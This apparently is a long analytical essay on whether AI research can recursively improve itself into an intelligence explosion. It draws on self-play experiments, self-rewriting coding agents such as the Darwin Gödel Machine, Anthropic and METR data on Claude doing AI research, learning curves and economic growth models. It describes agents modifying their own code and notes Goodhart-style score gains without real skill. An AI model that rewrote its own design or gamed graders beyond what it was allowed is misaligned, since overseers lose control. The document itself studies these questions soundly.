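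Running a solution's code can show whether it works, but not whether the problem was worth solving. A model could keep producing problems that are the right difficulty but resemble one another, and learn little about anything else. Self-play might raise a ceiling caused by a shortage of problems, but it would not help with work that no program can check. A fair test would train the same model with the same amount of computing, once through self-play and once on a fixed set of problems, and compare the fitted ceilings.

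### Agents that rewrite their own code

In all of these experiments, people designed the training method and the model could not change it. Other systems can change part of their own design. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

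Their system starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new version and keeps it in the archive if it still runs and can edit code. It keeps low-scoring versions too, because a later improvement may build on them.

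After 80 iterations, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to existing Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The new features included better editing tools and ways to handle long documents. They also helped with other models, so the agents had not just adapted to one model.

The most relevant comparison is with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version used the same language model but could not benefit from earlier improvements to the agent, and it did worse. This is better evidence of recursive self-improvement than a rising score alone, because it suggests that agents that were better at programming also made better changes to themselves. It does not show that improvement accelerated. The language model and the procedure for choosing agents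 and keeping the archive stayed the same throughout, so the improvements had to come from using the same model better, and there is probably a limit to how much that can help.

Successors loosen some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and that this brought gains in several fields. Such a system could in principle get better at finding improvements, as Good's argument requires. To show that it does, researchers would need to compare the gain per iteration early and late in a long run, on tasks hard enough to leave room for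 improvement.

### Comparing the curves

Improvement slows differently under a power law, an exponential approach to a limit and an S-curve. The table shows the percentage of avoidable error that remains under each curve, with all three set to remove about half of it after 8 units of practice. The power law has a learning rate of 20%, and the S-curve has a B of 1.7, as in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues.

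| Units of practice | Power law | Exponential approach | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| 2 | 80 | 84 | 91 |
| 4 | 64 | 71 | 76 |
| 8 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| 16 | 41 | 25 | 24 |
| 32 | 33 | 6 | 9 |
| 64 | 26 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 128 | 21 | 0.002 | 0.9 |

On the S-curve, the first few doublings remove a growing share of the remaining error, which a forecaster with only early data could mistake for the start of an explosion. Far beyond the midpoint, each doubling removes about 69% of what remains. The curve there follows Wright's law with a floor, but its learning rate is much higher than in industry, so the system reaches its limit after far fewer doublings. The exponential approach is even faster at the end. The two curves are almost the same between 8 and 32 units, so short experiments cannot reliably distinguish them.

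The ceiling can be hard to estimate even from a long run. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power-law curve with a ceiling to the first half of their longest run. The curve predicted an eventual score of 100%, but the actual scores levelled off near 65%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line in which each doubling of computing adds the same number of points. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, because most runs end before the plateau appears. Forecasts for maths were reliable up to about twice the computing used for the fit, and forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable.

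For a model that judges its own answers, an exponential approach to a limit is the best available description until the reward stops tracking correctness. After that, no curve that rises steadily to a limit can describe the results. When the answers are checked from outside the model and the set of problems is fixed, the S-curve has the strongest support. The self-rewriting agents have too few published scores to favour any of the three curves.

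A test score cannot exceed 100%, so some of the flattening comes from the scale. If a model starts at 0 and its ceiling is 100%, the S-curve formula becomes

R/(1 − R) = (C/M)^B

The left side is the odds of a correct answer, which grow as a power law without limit even though the score levels off. Similarly, a Go program's odds against a fixed opponent can keep growing after it wins almost every game. An S-shaped score curve therefore does not by itself show that a model is running out of things to learn.

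The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found are different because they are well below 100%. At a ceiling of 64.5%, the odds also level off, at about 1.8 to 1. Errors in the answer key might account for some of the missing points, but they cannot explain why a larger model had a higher ceiling. The limit was real for that model and training method. It rose when engineers changed the model or the method, but not with more practice alone.

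## Records of progress at AI companies

In those experiments, the ceiling rose when engineers changed the model or the method. AI companies now give a growing share of that engineering to their own models, so they are using their product to improve it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an unusually detailed record of this. The record comes mostly from the company itself, and it covers how much work Claude does in more detail than how much that work improves the next Claude.

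### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

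Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research as well as code. It uses a scale developed by the research organization Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

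The rise from 1% to 26% partly reflects where the threshold lies. If levels of automation vary between tasks along a bell curve whose width stayed constant, the February and August figures imply that the average task rose from about level 2.8 to about level 3.7, a little less than one level in six months.

The ratings are also hard to check. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based them on internal work records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

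A third measure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Claude's speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup in real training.

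Claude's research judgement has improved less clearly. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked various models for a better next step. Another Claude model judged the results. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for a second opinion, but the test doesn't show that it chooses experiments as well as the researchers do.

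OpenAI's use of its own models has grown quickly too. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

### From more code to more research

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had criticized an earlier staff survey in the company's February risk report. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed out that people answer such questions inaccurately.

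Other evidence suggests smaller gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. It also cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. That study tested much weaker models than those of 2026, so it is poor evidence about current gains, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

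In a separate note, METR (2026) offers a formula for converting extra code into extra research output:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the gain in a researcher's total output, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, g is how much faster AI makes coding, and σ is how easily extra code can replace other work. When σ is 1, the formula becomes U = g^β, and the amount of code rises by the same factor g. With eight times as much code, research output is 2.8 times as high if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, 1.9 times if it took 30%, and 1.2 times if it took 10%. Setting σ to 0.5 or 2 barely changes the first two results. All these estimates are probably too high, since they take the eightfold increase at face value.

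### The pace of improvement

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, so models released years apart can be compared. By Epoch's figures, the best score among public models rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, and by about 16 points in the second year. So while Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, the best public score rose at roughly its earlier pace.

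A newer investigation, published by METR on 5 November 2026, reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. The company gave METR access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In September, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. As thezvi concedes, the public models alone can still support a case for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for continuing acceleration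 relies on the unreleased models.

METR's report is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up AI research, because METR was free to draw its own conclusions. But outsiders cannot verify them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company's extensive redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

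### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The ECI rises both when companies use more computing and when they use it better. Algorithmic efficiency measures only how well they use it. It is the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability, so it doubles when reaching that level takes half as much computing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects widely differing estimates of how fast efficiency grows. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency triples every year. Gundlach and colleagues found that it grows by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Estimates for the whole training process include factors of 3.5 and 10 a year.

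Researchers usually calculate efficiency as the improvement that growth in computing does not explain, so any error in the computing figures becomes an error in the efficiency estimate. Those figures have been uncertain since 2024. Work by Gundlach and colleagues also suggests that many algorithmic advances help mainly at large scale. If so, efficiency would improve more slowly once computing stopped growing, however many researchers a company had.

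### Why automation can outrun progress

Part of the gap comes from the ECI's scale. Across models, each doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more points, so the index is roughly logarithmic in training compute. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, which should add 9 to 10 points a year. If efficiency triples each year, it should add another 7. The total of 16 to 18 points a year is close to the observed pace.

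If the growth rate of efficiency doubled, from threefold to ninefold a year, the index would gain about 24 points a year instead of 17. That increase of only about 40% would be easy to miss in a year of scattered scores. This makes METR's finding of a twofold acceleration more striking. With computing growing at its usual rate, efficiency would have to rise about 40-fold a year to double the pace of the index. Either Anthropic's algorithms improved that fast, its computing grew faster than usual, or the old relation between computing and the index no longer holds.

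Lags probably matter too, because a model's score depends on research done before its release. The models that the public could test by September therefore benefited little from the work that Claude led in August. If lags were the main explanation, unreleased models would be improving faster than the public trend, and METR's findings suggest that they are.

Bottlenecks could explain a more lasting gap. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, and extra code cannot replace any of the other work. The project then goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding would only double its speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

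Experiments may be a tighter bottleneck, because they need chips no matter how quickly someone writes the code. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to measure how well research labour can substitute for computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes their findings as inconclusive. According to thezvi, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

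The remaining problems may also be harder. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives some support to this view. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, for computing and other costs, to work on a version that people had already improved 78 times. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. Claude's 52-fold speedup came from code with far more room for improvement.

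These explanations are compatible, and the data are too coarse to determine how much of the gap each one explains. Lags should fade within a year or so, but the logarithmic scale will keep making gains in research speed look smaller. Of these explanations, only bottlenecks and rising difficulty would limit self-improvement itself.

### When would progress sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether AI's contribution to research is strong enough for progress to accelerate without growth in staff or computing. Its calculation multiplies three quantities:

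- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point
- the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three quantities exceeds 1. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first quantity, the return to research, is 1. It estimates the third at about 6.5. The second, the gain in research productivity from each additional point, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

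The estimated gain is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was not clear that AI helped engineers. If engineers' output has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff believe, the gain is about 9% per point, but if it has only doubled, the gain is about 4% per point.

The threshold depends strongly on how fast efficiency grows, which is disputed. The table uses the paper's other assumptions. For each estimate of efficiency growth, it also shows the implied learning rate for the computing a given model needs, with experience measured as accumulated research effort.

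| Growth of efficiency per year | Implied learning rate | Required gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 23% | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 44% | 18% |
| 3 times | 50% | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 55% | 13% |
| 10 times | 77% | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and according to the paper, the gain per point should rise. If the whole fourfold increase had come during the last eight points, the gain would have been nearly 20% per point, which is above the paper's threshold.

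Other corrections work in the opposite direction. Engineers' output is only one part of research effort, so a fourfold gain in it is a smaller gain for the company. Research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would mean a lower return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

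The calculation is therefore weak evidence that AI companies were below the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later finding of a twofold speedup does not settle the question, because Anthropic's inputs also changed as its progress accelerated.

### Progress plotted against experience

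The ECI trend relates progress to time and scaling studies relate it to computing, whereas a learning curve would relate it to experience. The learning rates in the table come from dividing one growth rate by another, so by Sahal's identity they do not show that experience caused the improvement. They are also much more uncertain than the rates for most factories, since the available estimates are consistent with any rate from 23% to 77%.

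The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to a production record because the task stays fixed. Its contributors made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of them and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% of speedup, or roughly 5,600 hours in total. If every 1% took 16 hours, speed would grow exponentially with experience, unlike in a factory that follows Wright's law. But 16 hours is a rough average, and the later steps may have taken much longer than the early ones.

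To find out, researchers would need to know how many hours contributors spent before each record, including hours spent on ideas that failed. Counting only the 82 successes would leave out most of that time.

For a company, the equivalent data would be a log of experiments, including failed ones. Each entry would need the date, the computing and staff time used, whether a person or a model proposed the idea, and how much the result improved the score on a fixed test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies for related figures, such as the computing used for each model since 2024, spending on each research input, and the share of technical advances that AI produced.

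Even a complete log would not be enough to identify the cause of improvement if everything in it grew together. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year, staff at the leading companies 2 to 3 times, and AI companies' revenue about 3 times. A regression could attribute the improvement to almost any of these, as at the Calship yard. A late delivery of chips might help to separate their effects if it cut the number of experiments while the staff stayed the same, just as wartime orders helped to separate the effects of experience and time.

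The paper suggests a more direct method, in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. This would be expensive with human researchers, but AI agents could supply the labour more cheaply. If the teams worked on the same problem for long enough, the results could also show whether teams that had run more experiments progressed faster with the same resources.

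## Are firms good evidence about self-improving AI?

An AI company that uses its models to build better models is also a firm, and firms have been improving themselves for a long time. Whether that history makes an intelligence explosion less likely depends on how closely self-improving AI resembles the firms that built it.

### Organizations as intelligences

In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, Benthall (2012) argued that many organizations, meaning coordinated groups of people and their computers, already fit the description of a self-improving, superhuman intelligence. They pursue goals, often far more effectively than any individual could. They can also raise money for computing power and AI research, so they have the means to make themselves smarter.

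Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote about the risks of AI, had objected to this view in an earlier conversation. He said that a company may be better than the median person at digging oil wells, but a superintelligence would be better than people at almost everything. He also said that skulls limit the size of the brains in an organization, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall replied that only the skills relevant to an organization's goals should count, and that many organizations already have warehouses of computers.

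Benthall has the better argument about breadth, because a system that was superhuman only at AI research could still start the self-improvement loop. The point about skulls is harder to answer, because a company in 2012 could buy as many computers as it liked, but people still did its research, and their brains stayed the same.

The post did not claim that organizations have failed to explode, though its readers came closer to arguing this. One commented that organizations "suffer from severe diminishing returns", and another answered that they rule the world anyway. In a later comment, a reader pointed out that diminishing returns are compatible with exponential growth and great breakthroughs, since humanity did extraordinarily well in the centuries when returns were diminishing. Similarly, solar panel makers gained less from each extra panel while prices fell exponentially.

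### Why returns diminish

The AI researcher François Chollet made the argument explicit in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that self-improving systems are already common and do not explode. His main example was science, which in his view has advanced roughly linearly although the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, also relied on diminishing returns, since good ideas become harder to find. (*Rebooting the singularity* announces a reply to recent philosophical critics, which Tom Davidson wrote with a co-author.)

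Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defends the possibility of an explosion but agrees that science gains little from additional scientists. By his own rough judgement, the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although it had far more scientists in the later period. He considers two kinds of explanation:

- The cause may lie in the problems. They may be getting harder, or discoveries may have to come one after another, which leaves extra researchers with little to do. Either would slow AI researchers too.
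- The cause may lie in people. Scientists exchange ideas through slow speech, spend years in school before they can contribute, and work in bureaucracies that back the wrong projects. AI researchers might avoid much of this.

Yudkowsky favours the human explanation, though he concedes that the sociology of science is not his field and offers no measurements to distinguish the two explanations. Game-playing programs provide some evidence for the other one. AlphaGo Zero had no bureaucracy and needed no schooling, yet its progress slowed markedly as it played more games. Human weaknesses therefore do not cause all of the slowdown in self-improving systems.

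The economist Robin Hanson approached the question through investment. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what a new technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. In his model, investors undertake the best projects first and demand higher returns before they will save more. With his figures, the yearly return on the worst project they undertake must be

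return = 1.6%/(0.5 − s)

where s is the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital. The 1.6% is the rate at which people discount the future minus the growth rate of the population. The 0.5 is the share of a project's benefits that investors keep, which Hanson admits is a somewhat arbitrary figure. The economy grows at s times the return.

| Share of capital making more capital (s) | Required return per year | Growth of the economy per year |
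|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 10% | 3% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 14% |
| 0.49 | 160% | 78% |

Very fast growth therefore requires a huge return on even the least attractive project. A technology could provide that only by improving almost every kind of production at once. Hanson doubted that a single technology could do so, because whatever improves most slowly becomes a bottleneck. For example, almost free electricity generation would make little difference at first, because most of what consumers pay for electricity is for transporting it.

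This helps explain why a steep learning curve in one industry does not make the whole economy grow explosively. It is weaker evidence about AI software, which could improve explosively inside one company while the economy grew at its usual rate. Hanson also did not rule out fast growth in general. Yudkowsky cites another of Hanson's papers from 1998, in which computers run software copies of human workers and the economy doubles within months.

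### Choosing a reference class

Psychologists have found that people predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall last year's date than if they plan this year's shopping in detail. Hanson recommends the same approach, called the outside view, for forecasts about AI. His reference class, however, is the few occasions when growth became permanently faster, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, rather than firms. From these, he estimated in 2008 that the economy might double every week to month after the next such change. The outside view can therefore support either a slow or a very fast forecast, depending on which past cases the forecaster chooses.

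Yudkowsky objects to extending any such curve beyond the conditions that produced it, an objection he borrows from Robert Lucas, the economist who praised the Liberty ship data. In 1976 Lucas warned that a historical relation between inflation and unemployment would not hold after a change in central bank policy, because employers and workers would change their expectations. Similarly, Moore's law describes what human engineers achieved at human speed. Yudkowsky imagines engineers who think a million times as fast and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. They would probably not need the usual eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips.

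He accepts that such engineers would often have to wait for the outside world, and compares them to a high-speed civilization in a box with slow internet access. The objection is valid but limited. Learning rates in factories are not fixed, since they have depended on how many engineers worked on problems and how urgently managers wanted solutions. But knowing that an old curve may stop holding is not enough to predict the new one. Comparing firms and AI systems one feature at a time helps with that.

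### What improves, and who improves it

Factory records show products getting cheaper, but they don't clearly show firms getting better at finding improvements. AI companies differ because their product can do research. A model that programs better can work on its successor, which makes faster growth more likely than the record of firms suggests. This applies only to improvements that help with research. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became superhuman at Go without becoming any better at designing neural networks.

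Self-improving AI also differs from a firm in that it could improve the mind doing the work. Yudkowsky points out that the people who invented farming, science and computers could not use those inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so all of economic history, including every learning curve, comes from minds of roughly constant quality. He looks to evolution for evidence about what happens when minds themselves improve. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection.

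This comparison depends on how much ability each step added, which we can infer only indirectly from fossils. Natural selection does not become a better designer when it produces a cleverer animal, so evolution is not a case of recursive self-improvement either. AI systems can modify their own minds, which is a good reason to expect faster progress than in firms, but nobody has measured how much faster.

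### When research by AI outweighs diminishing returns

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. Automation strengthens a technological feedback loop, in which better technology speeds up research, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together are stronger than the drag from ideas becoming harder to find.

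A simplified version with a single field shows how these forces combine. Suppose that 1% more research effort eventually makes software ρ% more efficient. AI does a share f of the research, and a fixed human staff does the rest. Each 1% gain in efficiency also brings in enough money to buy x% more computing power. The effects follow in sequence:

1. A gain of 1% in efficiency, with x% more computing power, provides (1 + x)% more AI labour.
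2. Research effort rises by f × (1 + x)%.
3. Efficiency rises by a further ρ × f × (1 + x)%.

Growth is explosive if the gain in the last step is larger than the original 1%:

ρ × f × (1 + x) > 1

In an ordinary factory f is zero, so only the weaker loop through sales remains.

The table applies the condition to the published estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient, again assuming that research effort triples every year.

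| Growth of efficiency per year | Return to research (ρ) | Share of research AI must do if computing is fixed | Extra computing per 1% gain (x) needed if AI does all research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | Even 100% is too little | 1.7% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | Even 100% is too little | 0.2% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 100% is the borderline | Any increase |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 88% | None |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 48% | None |

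Eth and Davidson judge that the return is probably above 1, which corresponds to the last two rows. But the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so they cannot establish whether automating software research would be enough by itself. The formula also leaves out the kind of bottleneck Amdahl's law describes, because in it extra AI labour can partly make up for a shortage of human labour.

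Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. The 5% matters because the loops reinforce each other. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that the chance each loop could sustain acceleration alone is about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the continuing disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

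### Copying what one mind knows

In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky blames the loss partly on the fact that people cannot copy skills. A team of AIs could have given every member the ability of the strongest. (He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example.)

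Firms have the same difficulty. Chip makers learn only about a third as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own, and they lose some of their knowledge when they move a process to another site. The memory chip industry gives a rough idea of how much perfect copying would save. A firm that has made 10 of the industry's 100 units has about 37 units of experience, counting what it learns from rivals. If it learned everything its rivals knew, it would have 100, and at a learning rate of 20% its costs would be 27% lower.

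That is a substantial gain, but it happens only once. Perfect copying would also prevent most forgetting, which is one cause of plateaus, but it would not by itself make the learning curve steeper.

Copying has a larger effect on the supply of researchers. A firm that wants another expert has to find or train one, whereas an AI company can start another copy as soon as it has the computing power. This lets the research workforce grow along with efficiency, as in the condition for explosive growth. But copies of one model may duplicate each other's work, and they share blind spots, as KataGo's networks did. Copying still makes rapid growth more likely, though a thousand copies are probably worth less than a thousand different researchers of the same ability.

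### Practice in the real world

Factories practice by making things for customers, and engineers discover many problems with a new machine only when they put it to use. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems will also need real-world practice for most skills. If so, automating AI research would not quickly produce a system that excels at everything.

He starts by observing that models become good at what they practise. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions of the work but few records of the work itself. Learning a job from descriptions is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A more efficient learning method would not help, because it cannot learn from records that do not exist.

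Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. An isolated AI could not check whether its simulated restaurant resembled a real one. Some of the information does not exist in advance, because customers reveal what they want only when they choose. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An AI cut off from the world would improve its test scores without improving much at the work the tests are meant to measure. Even in software, where tests are unusually good, Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

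Reed describes part of this as a guess. His best evidence is the way companies now train models. According to Mechanize, a supplier of training tasks, an engineer spends about a week building each task to correct a single observed failure. If training on one task improved many other skills, he argues, companies would not need to fix failures one at a time.

The best reply starts from the exception Reed makes for programming, which leaves complete records and allows quick tests. Programming is also a large part of AI research, so research could accelerate before AI had practised much else. That research might produce systems that need far less practice when they reach the outside world, and every copy could then use what any one copy learned on the job.

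Reed responds that researchers could not tell which learning method was better without a varied set of real problems. But they could partly compare methods using existing data, by hiding known results and testing which method predicts them best. Protein folding shows how much a model can learn from results that scientists have already collected. The approach is much less promising for skills such as negotiation, because there are few detailed records of what people did and how it turned out.

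Practice should therefore improve AI faster than it improves firms when computers can check the work, and at a rate more like that of firms when they can't. Without such checks, AI companies would gain experience mainly by selling AI to customers or running their own businesses. How fast their systems improved would then depend on how fast customers adopted them, as it did for solar panels.

### How long one round takes

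A feedback loop's generation time is the time it takes to go around once, and it can greatly affect how fast growth happens. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that atoms released late. Yudkowsky explains that if the prompt neutrons, which atoms release almost immediately, had reached the same ratio without the late ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast with the same gain per round.

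Rounds of improvement in firms are long. Managers at the car plant reviewed problems about every two weeks, and chip makers introduced a new generation of production technology every two or three years. For AI, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives round lengths of seconds for redesigning the code around a model, months for improving pretraining, and decades for replacing the machines that print chips. The fastest kinds of improvement change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out quickly.

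In equations such as dA/dt = k × A^r, every gain in capability feeds back immediately. In reality, capability rises in rounds, and after any finite number of rounds it is still finite. It can become infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into the time before that date, so the rounds must shorten towards zero quickly enough that their total duration is finite.

The table shows how many months it takes to complete a given number of rounds if the first takes 12 months.

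| Rounds completed | Every round takes 12 months | Round n takes 12/n months | Each round is 20% shorter | 20% shorter, but at least 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 60 | 27 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 120 | 35 | 54 | 54 |
| 20 | 240 | 43 | 59 | 64 |
| 50 | 600 | 54 | 60 | 94 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 62 | 60 | 144 |

If the first round takes 12 months and each later round is 20% shorter than the last, infinitely many rounds fit into 60 months. Capability then becomes infinite at that date even if each round adds only a fixed amount. If round n takes 12/n months, the rounds also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, so capability stays finite at every date. It can still outpace any exponential if each round doubles capability, because the number of doublings grows exponentially with time.

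If each round of improvement takes at least a month, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. When each round doubles capability, growth accelerates for almost five years and then settles at twelve doublings, or about 4,000-fold, a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a path of this shape as quite plausible. Progress would shift from an exponential at human speed to a much faster one at machine speed, then level off as it approached some limit on capability.

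Shorter rounds are therefore a reason to expect AI to improve faster than firms. Because each round has a minimum length, there is reason to doubt a literal singularity, but progress could still be too fast to manage. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does now.

Growth rates alone would not show which path AI was on. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would look explosive, but the same pattern would never lead to infinite growth at a finite date. The paper therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If a company's generation times had stopped shrinking, its progress might still be accelerating, but only because each generation achieved more.

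### Impossible, unlikely or conditional

People who cite firms as evidence may mean that an explosion is impossible, that it is unlikely, or that it could happen only if AI differed from firms in particular ways. The record does not show that an explosion is impossible, because it includes no firm whose product did most of the firm's research. Diminishing returns do not rule one out in principle either, because a strong enough feedback loop can outweigh them. Young's argument that learning by doing is bounded also allows new inventions to renew it, and AI might supply them.

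The claim that an explosion is unlikely also assumes that returns to AI research resemble the learning exponents of industrial products. Suppose AI did all the research and ρ were 0.32, the exponent for a learning rate of 20%. Growth would be explosive only if each 1% gain in efficiency brought in more than 2.1% more computing power. Even if ρ were 0.7, near the top of the industrial range, each 1% gain would have to bring in more than 0.43%. If these exponents applied to software research, there would be good reason to doubt that software alone could cause an explosion. But they are a poor proxy for the return to software research. Most direct estimates of that return are higher, though very uncertain.

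The conditional claim has the best support because it requires only that the same arithmetic applies to firms and AI systems. It would be wrong if AI research accelerated even though AI did little of the work and computing power grew no faster. A more useful test would be to automate nearly all the research on a fixed problem, hold computing power constant, and measure whether each doubling of efficiency took more or less time than the one before.
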